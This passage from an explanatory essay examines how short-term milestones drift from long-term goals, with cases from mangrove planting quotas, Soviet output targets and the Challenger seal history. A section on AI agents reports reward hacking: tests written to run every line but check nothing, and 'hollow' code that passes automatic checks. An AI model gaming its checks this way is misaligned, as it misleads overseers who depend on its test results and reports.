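# Milestone gaming and metric drift in long programs managed by short-term targets

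## What is a milestone, and how can it part from its goal?

Some undertakings, such as restoring a forest or building a national rail network, take so long that nobody can judge the result until near the end or afterward. Managers call a long undertaking of this kind, made of many stages, a program. They steer it by milestones, which are results they can check at a set stage and take as signs of progress toward the goal.

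Milestone gaming and metric drift are two ways this arrangement can fail. In gaming, people meet a milestone in ways that do not serve the goal. In drift, the link between the milestone and the goal weakens over time, whether or not anyone cheats. Either way, the people in charge may see steady success on the milestones while the goal goes unmet. Social scientists described the problem in the 1970s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken it up because developers use scores to train and direct AI systems.

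### Why long programs use milestones

A government that wants to restore mangroves, the trees that grow between the tides on tropical coasts, must wait years to know whether its effort has worked. Wodehouse and Rayment (2019) reviewed how long this takes in *Mangrove area and propagule number planting targets produce sub-optimal rehabilitation*. Survival for five to seven years suggests that a planted stand will last, but one study they cite found that plantations came to resemble natural mangroves only after 25 years.

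A ministry that waited 25 years to judge its results would learn too late that it had planted in the wrong places. It would also have to pay its planters long before it knew what they had achieved, and the officials who chose the sites would have retired. Much shorter delays also cause problems. Manheim (2023) notes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that a year-end bonus may motivate people less than immediate feedback does.

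So the ministry counts seedlings planted each year. The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Any milestone for a distant goal is an imperfect proxy. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives a reason, which is that people need the proxy now, so it cannot contain information that will exist only later. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether other laboratories will be able to repeat a study, but they have to decide whether to publish it before anyone has tried.

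Budgets further limit which milestones a program can use. According to the review *Forest landscape restoration*, the number of trees or hectares planted remains the main indicator in practice because it is the easiest, although it does not show whether the trees survive. Few planters seem to check on the trees later. *The road to recovery*, a synthesis of replanting results from tropical and subtropical Asia, cites a finding that only 5% of tree-planting projects' websites and reports mentioned monitoring.

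A ministry can learn something about its future forest from a seedling count, but it would learn far more by waiting a year or so and counting the living plants. Wodehouse and Rayment found no significant difference in survival between plantings one to two years old and older plantings, which suggests that most of the deaths came in the first year. The later count would still not show whether fish and shrimp would return to the forest to breed.

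### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody uses it to steer people or machines. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first reference to a paper he gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Goodhart was writing about central banks, which began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

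Goodhart later described the remark as a humorous aside based on limited observation. By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974, but surprisingly the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The wording that most people now know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *Improving ratings* (1997), about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

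The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier, and presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. His conclusion, known as Campbell's law, is that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

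Campbell's clearest example comes from Texarkana, where contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the test. The scores stopped measuring what the children had learned, which is the damage Goodhart described, and the lessons got worse. Campbell still thought tests may well be valuable where teachers aim at general competence.

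Campbell called the evidence mostly anecdotal, though it ranged from police statistics to studies of Soviet factories run by output targets. Both laws describe a tendency, but neither specifies how strong it is or under what conditions it fails.

### How the seedlings and the forest come apart

Gaming is the most familiar way a milestone parts from its goal. A person games a milestone by meeting it in a way they know, or could easily see, does not serve the goal. In a reforestation program, the crudest method is to report the same planted plot twice. India's national auditor examined the Green India Mission, a federal program launched in 2014, and found sites with overlapping coordinates, where the same land was recorded as planted more than once or under different schemes. The auditor also had 153 plantation sites checked by satellite. According to Mathrubhumi's *CAG report exposes Green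 India Mission failures*, 70% of them showed no noticeable improvement in tree cover, although the states had reported significant progress.

Overlapping coordinates do not prove intent, because a clerk may have copied a number wrongly. A crew can also game a planting target without filing a false report, by planting seedlings in ground it knows is barren and accurately reporting how many it planted.

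Selection can also separate a milestone from its goal, without any bad intent. Suppose a ministry hires twenty contractors and each year renews the ten that planted the most seedlings. Some plant fast because their crews are skilled, and others because they never stop to check the soil. The ministry renews both kinds because it looks only at the number planted. After a few rounds it has dropped many of its slow, careful crews, even though no contractor has changed its methods.

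*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, illustrates the same effect with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with basketball skill, so the tallest recruits will on average disappoint. The paper adds that strong selection can lead to extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds, a problem that may not show up under weaker selection.

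A target can affect which sites and methods are chosen, as well as which contractors. Wodehouse and Rayment assessed 119 attempts to plant mangroves in 13 villages in Thailand and the Philippines. The Philippine environment department gives its field offices quotas for planted area. To fill a quota, an office needs a large tract of unclaimed land, which on a crowded coast is often a mudflat. Mudflats are mostly too low and wet for mangroves. Planting there had a mean survival rate of 1.4%, compared with 30% in the middle of the mangrove zone.

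Villagers mostly planted one genus, *Rhizophora*, possibly because its sprouted seeds are easy to collect and need no nursery. They planted it even on mudflats, where it is unlikely to take root. The researchers estimated that 47% of the attempts were on sites that would never become mangrove, and 37% were on sites where the trees would have come back without help. Planting was needed in the remaining 16%, but every seedling counted equally toward the target, wherever it was planted.

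Selection and gaming can be hard to tell apart because both leave the same dead seedlings. Scientific papers, planting manuals and the Philippine press had all reported that mudflat planting fails. An official who had read them and sent crews to the mudflats anyway was gaming the quota, but a villager who planted where the official pointed was not. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because punishing dishonest officials does not change a quota that leads honest ones to plant on mudflats.

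Sometimes a milestone is right when the ministry sets it but stops serving its goal as conditions change, which is the clearest case of metric drift. Suppose the ministry surveyed its coast well and told the field offices to plant a certain number of seedlings each year in a strip at exactly the right height above the tide. Then the sea rises. Wodehouse and Rayment point out that mangroves will have to retreat inland and uphill over the coming decades. The offices follow the unchanged target and keep planting the strip on the old map, with the right species and proper care, but fewer of the seedlings survive each year. Manheim lists this as a failure separate from cheating, in which people keep applying a once-useful measure after it has lost its validity.

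A milestone can also part from its goal through staleness and selection together. This seems to have happened to the monetary targets of the 1970s, since the economy changed just as the banks began to put pressure on the targets.

All of this differs from honest failure. A fire can kill a well-planted forest in its tenth year, and that does not make the earlier seedling counts misleading. A program can also miss its target openly. The Green India Mission was meant to add 1.4 million hectares of forest cover in ten years. *CAG audits flag gaps in Green India Mission, railway amenities* (Firoz, 2026) reports that it added about 0.034 million and received less than half of the money approved for its early years. The New Indian Express' *CAG flags poor planning, funding gaps* (2026) also reports poor planning and weak coordination. Because the target was for forest cover rather than seedlings,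 the figure itself shows the failure. The mission's double-counted plots, however, are a probable example of gaming.

The main danger is hollowing out, in which a program meets its milestones but does not reach the goal they stood for. The Philippine National Greening Program may be an example. In *Is the Philippines' reforestation drive coming up short?*, Bonzo, Constantaras and Lun (2025) describe a brochure in which the government credits the program with 1.8 billion seedlings on two million hectares. They met the program's architect, Marlo Mendoza, who had written its manual as a senior official. In *National Greenwashing Program* (2025), the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism's version of the same investigation, Mendoza admits that the official picture of thriving forests does not match what is happening on the land.

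The national Commission on Audit (COA) had already concluded in *National Greening Program* (2019) that rushing the work without adequate preparation had wasted resources. The admission, the audit and the doubts raised by satellite images show that the figure of 1.8 billion seedlings is a poor measure of the forest's condition, though they do not show that the whole two million hectares are bare.

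### How a score steers an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task, such as writing computer code, running it and correcting the mistakes. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and some procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's internal settings to make the kinds of action that led to high rewards more likely. After many rounds, the agent is good at whatever raises the reward. The developer's purpose enters the process only through the reward, which is why *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the objective an AI system learns from as, at best, a proxy for the true goal.

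For code, the reward often comes from a test, an automatic check that runs the agent's code and compares the result with the right answer. For a written reply, it may come from a reward model, a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of how a reward model can reward the wrong thing. Suppose good answers tend to be long because they contain more information. The reward model may then learn to favor length, and training against it will produce answers that are longer but no better. As in the contractors' case, this results from selection on a score, without any intent to deceive. The paper describes the AI models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, but cautions that later ones might not be.

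A score can also influence what an AI agent does after training. A developer may tell the agent to keep working until a test passes, or may run it ten times and keep the highest-scoring attempt. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not want. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to maximize test coverage, the share of a codebase that its tests run. The agent can write tests that run every line but check nothing. The paper also cites a category of 2,243 recorded agent runs with "hollow" implementations, which pass the automatic check without doing the work it is meant to verify.

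The horizon is how far ahead the consequences of an action count in the objective. Developers often set it with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The horizon can also end abruptly, when the task ends and scoring stops. If an agent ran the planting program and earned its reward on the day of planting, it would earn the same reward for a seedling that died the next week as for one that lived for a century. A longer horizon would correct this, but someone would have to wait to see which trees survived or predict it, and the ministry counted seedlings because it could do neither well.

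A program managed by milestones repeats this kind of selection at every stage, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone sees the final result. The errors might stay small, cancel out, or build on one another. Even when a proxy weakens, the goal is not always lost. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes cases in which the goal still reaches its maximum and others in which it falls to its minimum. Do programs lose their goals only occasionally, because some milestones are badly chosen, or does managing by steps itself cause the loss?

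## What happened when Soviet industry was run by output targets?

The Soviet Union ran its industry by output targets for about sixty years, beginning with the first five-year plan in 1928. Its planners knew that managers gamed the targets, and they repeatedly changed what the targets measured. None of these changes solved the problem, which suggests that a poor choice of milestone was not the whole problem.

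### From a five-year plan to a monthly target

A five-year plan set out how fast steel, coal, machinery and other industries should grow. Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up annual plans, and the ministry in charge of each industry divided its targets among its factories. The ministry and the factory then split the year's target into quarters and months, which let officials check progress toward a five-year goal every month.

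The planners could not specify everything they wanted. Popov (2022) estimates in *The central planning model of the Soviet Union of 1950-1970s* that they planned at most 750,000 items, while the economy produced about 25 million. To set a target for a factory that made many different products, they had to add the products together by weight or by value in rubles.

According to Harrison's *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (1998), the main parts of the Soviet system of output targets had taken shape by 1932. Managers and workers earned bonuses for meeting the plan's target for total output and automatically lost them if they fell short. A shortfall could also bring a police investigation. The planners had few other sanctions, because labor was too scarce for dismissal to be much of a threat and the state did not close factories that lost money.

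### How managers met their targets

A manager was safest with a target that the factory could easily meet. The American economist Joseph Berliner described the resulting tactics in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés. Harrison, who builds on Berliner's work, describes managers who hid part of their factory's capacity and complained that their targets were impossible. Some also produced less than they could, to make the complaint credible. Planners could seldom tell whether a factory lacked machines or effort.

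Managers could also falsify their output reports, but the punishment was harsh, and the fraud worked only if customers who had not received the goods kept quiet. It was safer to meet the plan's targets literally, by putting effort into whatever was measured and neglecting the rest.

The British economist Alec Nove wrote in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick because the mills had targets in tons. A mill that accepted an order for thin sheet risked missing its target, since the same number of sheets weighed less. Nove reported similar faults in glass and paper. He also described trucks making useless journeys because their depots had targets in ton-kilometers. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories were making heavy chandeliers because their targets were also set by weight.

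Nove called such examples semi-anecdotal, and they do not show how much of Soviet output was defective in this way. The most famous story, about a factory that met its quota with one giant nail, is a joke from a cartoon that the satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed around 1960.

Soviet customers who wanted thin sheet did not switch to another mill, though customers in a market could have. Kushnirsky, who had worked for almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan before emigrating, reports in *Soviet Planning* that buyers agreed to almost any terms because a supplier they had annoyed could delay deliveries and ruin the buyers' plans.

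Deadlines also affected the pace of factory work. A month often began slowly, while materials were late, and ended in a rush that Russians called *shturmovshchina*, or storming. Workers in a hurry had less time to check the goods or maintain the machines, but their output still counted toward the month's target. Kushnirsky describes an annual version in the energy industries, where power producers about to miss their sales plan pressed other enterprises to take as much energy as possible before the year ended. Much of that energy was wasted.

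On Soviet farms, a target for one stage of the work could harm the final result. *Reconstructing the Soviet Planned Economy* (Berliner, 1992) explains that farms traditionally paid tractor drivers by the amount of land they plowed. If a driver plowed badly and the harvest was poor months later, nobody could hold the driver responsible. Some farms tried paying one brigade for all the work from plowing to harvest, based on the final crop.

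### Changing the measure

Until 1965 the main target for most factories was the gross value of their output, which included unfinished goods. A factory could therefore meet its plan by piling up half-made products. The 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales revenue, so only goods a customer had accepted would count. But customers accepted nearly everything. Managers also turned to products that used a lot of expensive material or parts bought from other factories, since these raised revenue with little extra work.

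Gosplan responded with more targets. It restored a target for labor productivity in 1973, dropped sales revenue as a target for power and gas in the following two years, and set targets for the share of high-quality goods from 1976. In 1979 the government made productivity a main basis for bonuses and told most industries to calculate it from net output, which leaves out the cost of materials. Kushnirsky, writing soon afterward, expected factories to switch to labor-intensive goods.

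The 1965 reform had also cut the number of products with their own central targets to about 2,700 by the end of the decade. By 1981 the number was back to about 4,000, roughly its level before the reform. Kushnirsky describes a regular cycle in which planners welcomed each new indicator as a remedy, later noticed its faults, and took a few more years to replace it.

### How "unchanged prices" changed

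If the planners had set ruble targets in current prices, factories could have met them by charging more. So from 1928 to 1950 the planners valued output at the prices of a single accounting year, 1926/27, and called these "unchanged prices". Harrison used the archives of Gosplan and the state statistical office to trace what happened to these prices.

The trouble came from products that had not existed in 1926/27, because each needed an invented 1926/27 price. At first, the factory had to use the product's price at the start of mass production, or its average price over the first three months. A new product costs most to make at that point, because the factory is producing few of them and is still learning how. Prices in general were also rising, and one estimate that Harrison cites puts them at three to five times their 1928 level by 1937. The high initial costs and inflation became a lasting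 part of the new product's "unchanged" price.

Suppose a factory makes a pump that sold for 100 rubles in 1926/27 and takes 10 hours of work. In 1933 it brings out a slightly better pump, which costs 300 rubles during the first three months. Once the workers have learned to make it, the new pump takes only 12 hours, but it still counts as 300 rubles toward the factory's target. In 1,200 hours the factory could make 120 old pumps, counted as 12,000 rubles, or 100 new ones, counted as 30,000. Switching to the new pump raises its measured output two and a half times, even though it makes fewer pumps.

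Harrison models this with a ministry that makes one unit of old products and x units of new ones. The current price of the old products is p times their 1926/27 price. The new products entered the accounts at price m and now sell at price n. Output is 1 + mx at "unchanged" prices and p + nx at current prices. If there are hardly any new products, the ratio of the first to the second is close to 1/p, so the "unchanged"-price measure removes inflation as the planners intended. If the ministry makes only new products and keeps replacing them, m stays equal to n and the ratio is 1, so the measure removes no inflation.

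The official ruble figures for 1935 fit this pattern. Heavy industry, which included machinery, introduced new products quickly, while the light and food industries did so slowly.

| Industry | At "unchanged" prices | At current prices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 25.1 | 25.6 | 0.98 |
| Light | 5.9 | 12.7 | 0.47 |
| Food | 6.6 | 16.5 | 0.40 |

These ratios are not conclusive by themselves, because the state subsidized machinery and heavy industry may therefore have had less inflation to remove. But Soviet officials compared their prices with foreign ones in 1934 and found that the "unchanged" prices of new metal products were often four or five times import prices, or more. For metal products as a whole, Soviet prices were only about one and a half times American prices.

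This metric drift came from the measure itself, because it would have happened even if every manager had followed the pricing rule honestly. Managers then had good reason to exploit the drift by shifting production to their most overpriced new products. Berliner later described factories that relaunched old products with trivial changes to get a higher price, though Harrison found no direct evidence of this before 1950.

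The planners tried to correct the prices in 1935. Under the new rule, a factory had to reduce the price of a new product by the amount of inflation since 1926/27, which it estimated from a similar product it already made. The factory could choose which product to use. If it chose one introduced in 1934, whose "unchanged" price already included most of the inflation, the new product's price hardly fell.

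Officials were also reluctant to lower the prices already in use, because that would have meant revising the government's published growth figures. They ruled that price corrections should not normally change a ministry's total output by more than 1%. In 1937 the commission in charge of the prices let a ministry cancel a cut in the "unchanged" prices of leather shoes, because the cut would have reduced the ministry's measured output too much.

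Using these prices, the government announced that national income had grown more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950, and industrial output about elevenfold. Harrison does not estimate how much of this growth was real. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, reports that national output in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level according to Soviet statistics, but 5.8 times according to an independent estimate by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The two series do not cover exactly the same activities, so new-product prices cannot explain the entire gap.

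The fixed prices still served part of their purpose. Harrison compared samples of old products before and after the 1935 reform and found no significant rise in their "unchanged" prices. To inflate the factory's figures, a manager at least had to introduce a new product, which took more work than raising a price. The government abandoned the system at the end of 1950, but by 1953 it was planning in "unchanged" prices again, using those of 1952.

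### The ratchet effect

Planners who do not know what a factory can produce will look at what it produced last year. If they raise the target whenever the factory does well, the manager has a reason to hold back output. Economists call this incentive the ratchet effect. Bhaskar (2014) traces its place in the debate on Soviet planning to Berliner's 1957 book.

Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 10 for meeting this year's target of 100 units, plus 0.2 for every unit above it. The factory can make 120 this year but only 115 next year, when a furnace is due for repair. If the manager makes all 120, this year's bonus is 14. Next year's target then rises to 120, the factory misses it, and there is no bonus. If the manager stops at 105 this year, the bonus is 11. Next year's target is then 105, the factory makes 115, and the bonus is 12. By holding back, the manager earns 23 over the two years instead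 of 14, and the country loses 15 units of output.

The same problem affected factories' use of materials. Kushnirsky reports that Gosplan set each year's allowance from the previous year's actual use and then required a reduction. Factories kept their stated needs high enough that they could cut them every year and still meet the plan. A factory that found a way to save steel had little reason to reveal the full saving at once.

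### A bonus for honest pledges

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a bonus rule that was supposed to make managers reveal what they could produce. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes how it worked. Planners assigned a factory a provisional target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory then pledged its own target, which could be higher or lower. The bonus rose by a set rate for each unit pledged above the assigned target. If the factory produced more than it pledged, it earned less than that rate on each extra unit, and if it produced less, it lost more than that rate on each missing unit.

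As an illustration, let the rates be 0.5 for pledging above the assigned target, 0.3 for exceeding the pledge and 0.7 for falling short of it. The assigned target is 100 and the factory can really make 120. These pledges would add the following amounts to its basic bonus:

- **A pledge of 110** earns 5 for the pledge and 3 for the ten extra units, which makes 8.
- **A pledge of 120** earns 10.
- **A pledge of 130** earns 15 for the pledge but loses 7 for the ten missing units, which leaves 8.

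An honest pledge of 120 earns the most. Each additional unit pledged up to 120 earns 0.5 instead of 0.3, while each unit pledged beyond 120 earns 0.5 but incurs a penalty of 0.7. The result holds for any three rates in the same order, and Soviet rules required the lowest and highest rates to differ from the middle one by at least 30%.

A real manager would not know the factory's output in advance. Weitzman shows that the best pledge is then one the factory will meet with a probability of (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.3), or one half. A larger penalty for falling short would make pledges more cautious. Planners might want that from a supplier of raw materials, whose missed deliveries can stop many other factories.

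Weitzman also explains why the planners kept targets instead of paying factories for whatever they produced. The planners had to know in advance what each factory would deliver, because other factories depended on it. An unexpected surplus of a part might be almost worthless, while a shortage could be disastrous.

This calculation covers one year, and its result may not hold over several because of the ratchet. Suppose each year's assigned target is the factory's output from the year before. A factory that pledges and makes 120 in the first year earns 10, but its target then rises to 120, so it earns nothing extra for making 120 again in the second year. If it pledges and makes only 100 in the first year, it earns nothing extra that year and 10 in the second, when it makes 120. The total is 10 either way, so the factory has no reason to make the additional 20 units in the first year. If it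 holds back, it still keeps its pledges, but the planners do not learn how much it could have made.

Weitzman's 1976 paper acknowledges this problem but leaves it out of the calculation. The new rule was meant to ease it by having planners set the assigned targets and rates for all five years at the start of a plan. That should confine the temptation to hold back mostly to the period when planners were preparing the next plan. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) then models a factory over many periods, with targets that respond to its output, so the factory has to weigh a higher bonus now against harder targets later.

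The remedy depends on planners keeping their word, but Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) object in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners usually do not bind themselves in advance. In their model, the planner observes the first year's output and then sets whatever terms suit the second year. A productive factory may then imitate an unproductive one. To prevent this, the planner may have to pay a higher bonus rate in the first year than would otherwise be best. Kushnirsky's account supports the objection, because bonus rules varied even within an industry and changed substantially over time.

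Setting targets does not always produce the ratchet effect. An experiment in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial effect that labor market competition nearly eliminated. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) studied present-day managers and rejected the effect, most clearly where firms could make credible long-term commitments. A Soviet factory had neither protection, since it could not take its work to another planner or rely on its current one not to change the rules.

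### How far were the targets to blame?

Soviet industry grew quickly for decades under this system. Popov ranks the Soviet Union as the second-fastest-growing country between 1928 and 1970, after Japan. Harrison's 2002 study, which uses Western rather than official Soviet estimates, finds that output per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in the late 1920s to more than a third in 1973. To achieve this growth, the state held down consumption and coerced people to work harder, and its seizure of farms and grain led to a famine that killed millions.

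The government mostly got what it gave priority to. Under the more ambitious version of the first five-year plan, output of machinery, materials and other producer goods grew 16% more than planned, while consumer goods achieved only 59% of their planned growth and farm output fell. These are official figures, so the inflated prices of new machinery probably overstate the growth in producer goods, but the country did build a heavy industry.

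Popov argues that the planners shaped the economy mainly by choosing which large projects to pay for first, and much less through output targets. A new railway or steelworks created demand for materials, the shortages pushed up prices, and suppliers used the higher profits to expand. Popov points out that growth deviated from the plan by an average of 39% to 58% of planned growth in the plans of the 1930s and 1940s, and by 14% to 19% in the 1950s and 1960s. Extending past trends would have predicted growth better than the plans did.

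This is good evidence that national targets did not determine national growth, but it is much weaker evidence about the targets that factories faced. A mill manager could earn a bonus by rolling steel too thick, whether or not the country met its plan.

Popov also gives a different explanation for the later slowdown, in which output per worker went from growing about 6% a year during the 1950s to half that rate a decade later, and to only about 1% by the 1980s. The factories built in the 1930s were wearing out, and planners kept spending on new capacity to relieve shortages when they needed to replace old machines. Managers earned bonuses for fulfilling the plan throughout this period, so gaming alone cannot explain the slowdown. Gaming may have become more harmful, however, because tonnage is a better guide to a country's needs when it is short of basic steel than when its customers want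 many different kinds. The growth figures are not enough to separate this effect from the aging of the machines.

Kushnirsky thought the main problem was that people who used resources bore none of the risk, and that the search for a better indicator missed this. The problem also appeared outside the output targets, in construction. In 1970 the country had about 35,000 building projects under way, roughly three times as many as it could finish on schedule, because ministries lost nothing by starting more. A steel mill preferred to make thick sheet because its target was set in tons, but it could do so for years only because its customers could not refuse the sheet.

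Harrison notes that the Defense Ministry controlled the specifications of its weapons and could reject those that did not meet them, so military factories could not pass off trivially altered weapons as new ones, though they found other ways to take advantage. The ministry's power did not stop prices from drifting. Weapons changed so often that by 1940 their "unchanged" prices had lost any link with 1926/27 prices, and in 1945 the country's military output was worth slightly more at "unchanged" prices than at current ones.

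## Did schedule pressure cause the Challenger disaster?

The American space shuttle program's decisions are much better documented than those made under Soviet output targets, because two official inquiries examined the program's files after the Challenger accident. The Soviet targets caused damage slowly, and few records show how any one bad decision was made.

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. The record supports only a limited role for schedule pressure. NASA was trying to increase its flights from nine a year to 24, which made it slower to stop and repair a fault it knew about, but it had begun to accept that fault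 when it was flying only two or three times a year.

### How the flight rate came to stand for the goal

NASA had promoted the shuttle from the start as a vehicle that would make spaceflight "routine and economical", according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan told the program to put routine, cost-effective access to space first. Launches were easy to count, while the program's success at that goal would take more than a year or two to judge. An early plan called for one launch a week. NASA lowered the figure several times, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990.

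Flying more often would also lower the average cost of a flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) puts the program's fixed costs at about $1.2 billion a year and the additional cost of each flight at about $60 million. At those rates, nine flights in a year would cost about $193 million each, and 24 would cost $110 million each. The annual total would still rise from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion, and the committee warned that the cost per flight could be misleading.

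The flight rate was therefore a reasonable proxy for routine access and for the price of a launch. It was no guide to safety, because a flight that came back with a damaged seal counted the same as one that came back intact. It was also a target that NASA kept missing:

| Fiscal year | Flights planned in 1976 | Flights planned in August 1983 | Flights made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
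| 1985 | 58 | 12 | 8 |

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. Unlike a Soviet mill, which could meet its target in tons and still produce the wrong steel, NASA never met its target. The harm came from what it gave up in trying to meet it.

### What the extra flights used up

Spare parts ran short first. NASA had planned to have enough by the spring of 1986 for 12 flights a year, but by then it had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed. It had also cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that its managers had requested for parts and supplies. Such cuts saved little, because putting off $11.2 million of purchases in one year would cost NASA nearly three times as much over the next two years.

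Technicians made up the shortage by taking parts from other shuttles, including 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed for its last flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology calculated that they had borrowed an average of 14 parts per mission in 1984 and 1985, and an average of 65 for the two missions of January 1986. Each swap doubled the work and added another chance of damaging a shuttle. Before the accident, the shortage had not seriously delayed any flight, so it did not show up in the flight rate. Horace Lamberth, who directed shuttle engineering at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, expected it to cripple the program that spring, when no idle shuttle would have been left to borrow from.

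Crews were also about to lose training time. NASA's two simulators could prepare astronauts for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the Rogers Commission that later in 1986 somebody would have had to make the first request to delay a flight because its crew was not trained.

Late changes to the cargo made the training problem worse. NASA settled each flight's plans in steps, including one about eight months before launch and another at five months. On flights from April 1984 onward, only 60% of major changes came before the eight-month step. More than 20% came in the last five months, when a change could increase the work required by about 30%. When one satellite owner asked to postpone its launch, NASA had to rearrange the cargo of four flights.

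Some workers at Kennedy put in 72 hours a week or more. On January 6, 1986, console operators mistakenly drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from a shuttle's tank minutes before a planned launch. They were 11 hours into their third straight 12-hour night shift, and investigators named fatigue as a major factor.

Of NASA's shortages, the lack of time to learn from the last flight bears most directly on the accident. Each flight tested the booster seals, but NASA was approving the next launch before it had the results. It held its top-level review of Challenger's readiness on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found erosion in the same kind of seal whose failure would destroy Challenger.

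### Nine years of warnings about a seal

Each booster consisted of steel segments that workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these field joints, one as a backup for the other, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. O-rings also sealed the joint at the nozzle. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings.

A test in 1977 showed that pressure inside the booster made a field joint open slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol thought the problem was minor, and the basic design stayed the same. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. It then listed the joint among the parts whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle and kill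 the crew. NASA required a backup for such parts, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two NASA officials told the Rogers Commission that the purpose of the waiver was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

Hot gas had already eroded a field-joint O-ring by 0.053 inches on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and nobody raised this at the top-level review for the next flight. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the damage could never be deeper than 0.090 inches. An O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held in a laboratory test. NASA continued to fly on this margin of about 5%.

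One of NASA's preflight checks was probably making the erosion worse. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure. The stronger flow of air blew holes in the putty, and during launch these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Nozzle seals showed heat damage on 12% of flights when technicians tested them at 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew about this effect but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each ring could pass the test.

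In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch yet. Gas blew past the first O-ring in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the second. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis was down to one page when it reached the headquarters review, and that page did not mention temperature.

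Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring would spring back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. During a launch, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

The worst damage before the accident occurred in April 1985. The first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal notice that NASA had to resolve or justify the problem before flying. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Mulloy testified that the constraint only required him to present the latest data at each review and show that the damage was within past experience. The Rogers Commission found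 no mention of the constraint or the waivers in the review documents.

Marshall kept a list of unsolved problems, and engineers normally closed a problem only after fixing it and checking the repair. Late in 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close the problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the seal problem, including tests that Thiokol still planned to do. When the inquiry asked Russell why he had proposed closing it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch.

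Mulloy called the entry a mistake, said he had rejected the request, and blamed the entry for the constraint's absence from Challenger's readiness review. But the top-level review took place eight days before the entry, when the list showed only that Thiokol had asked for closure. This looks like milestone gaming on a small scale, since closing the problem shortened the list without fixing the seal. Nobody at Thiokol hid the fault, though, and the letter asking for closure also said a full solution would take some time.

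### The evening before the launch

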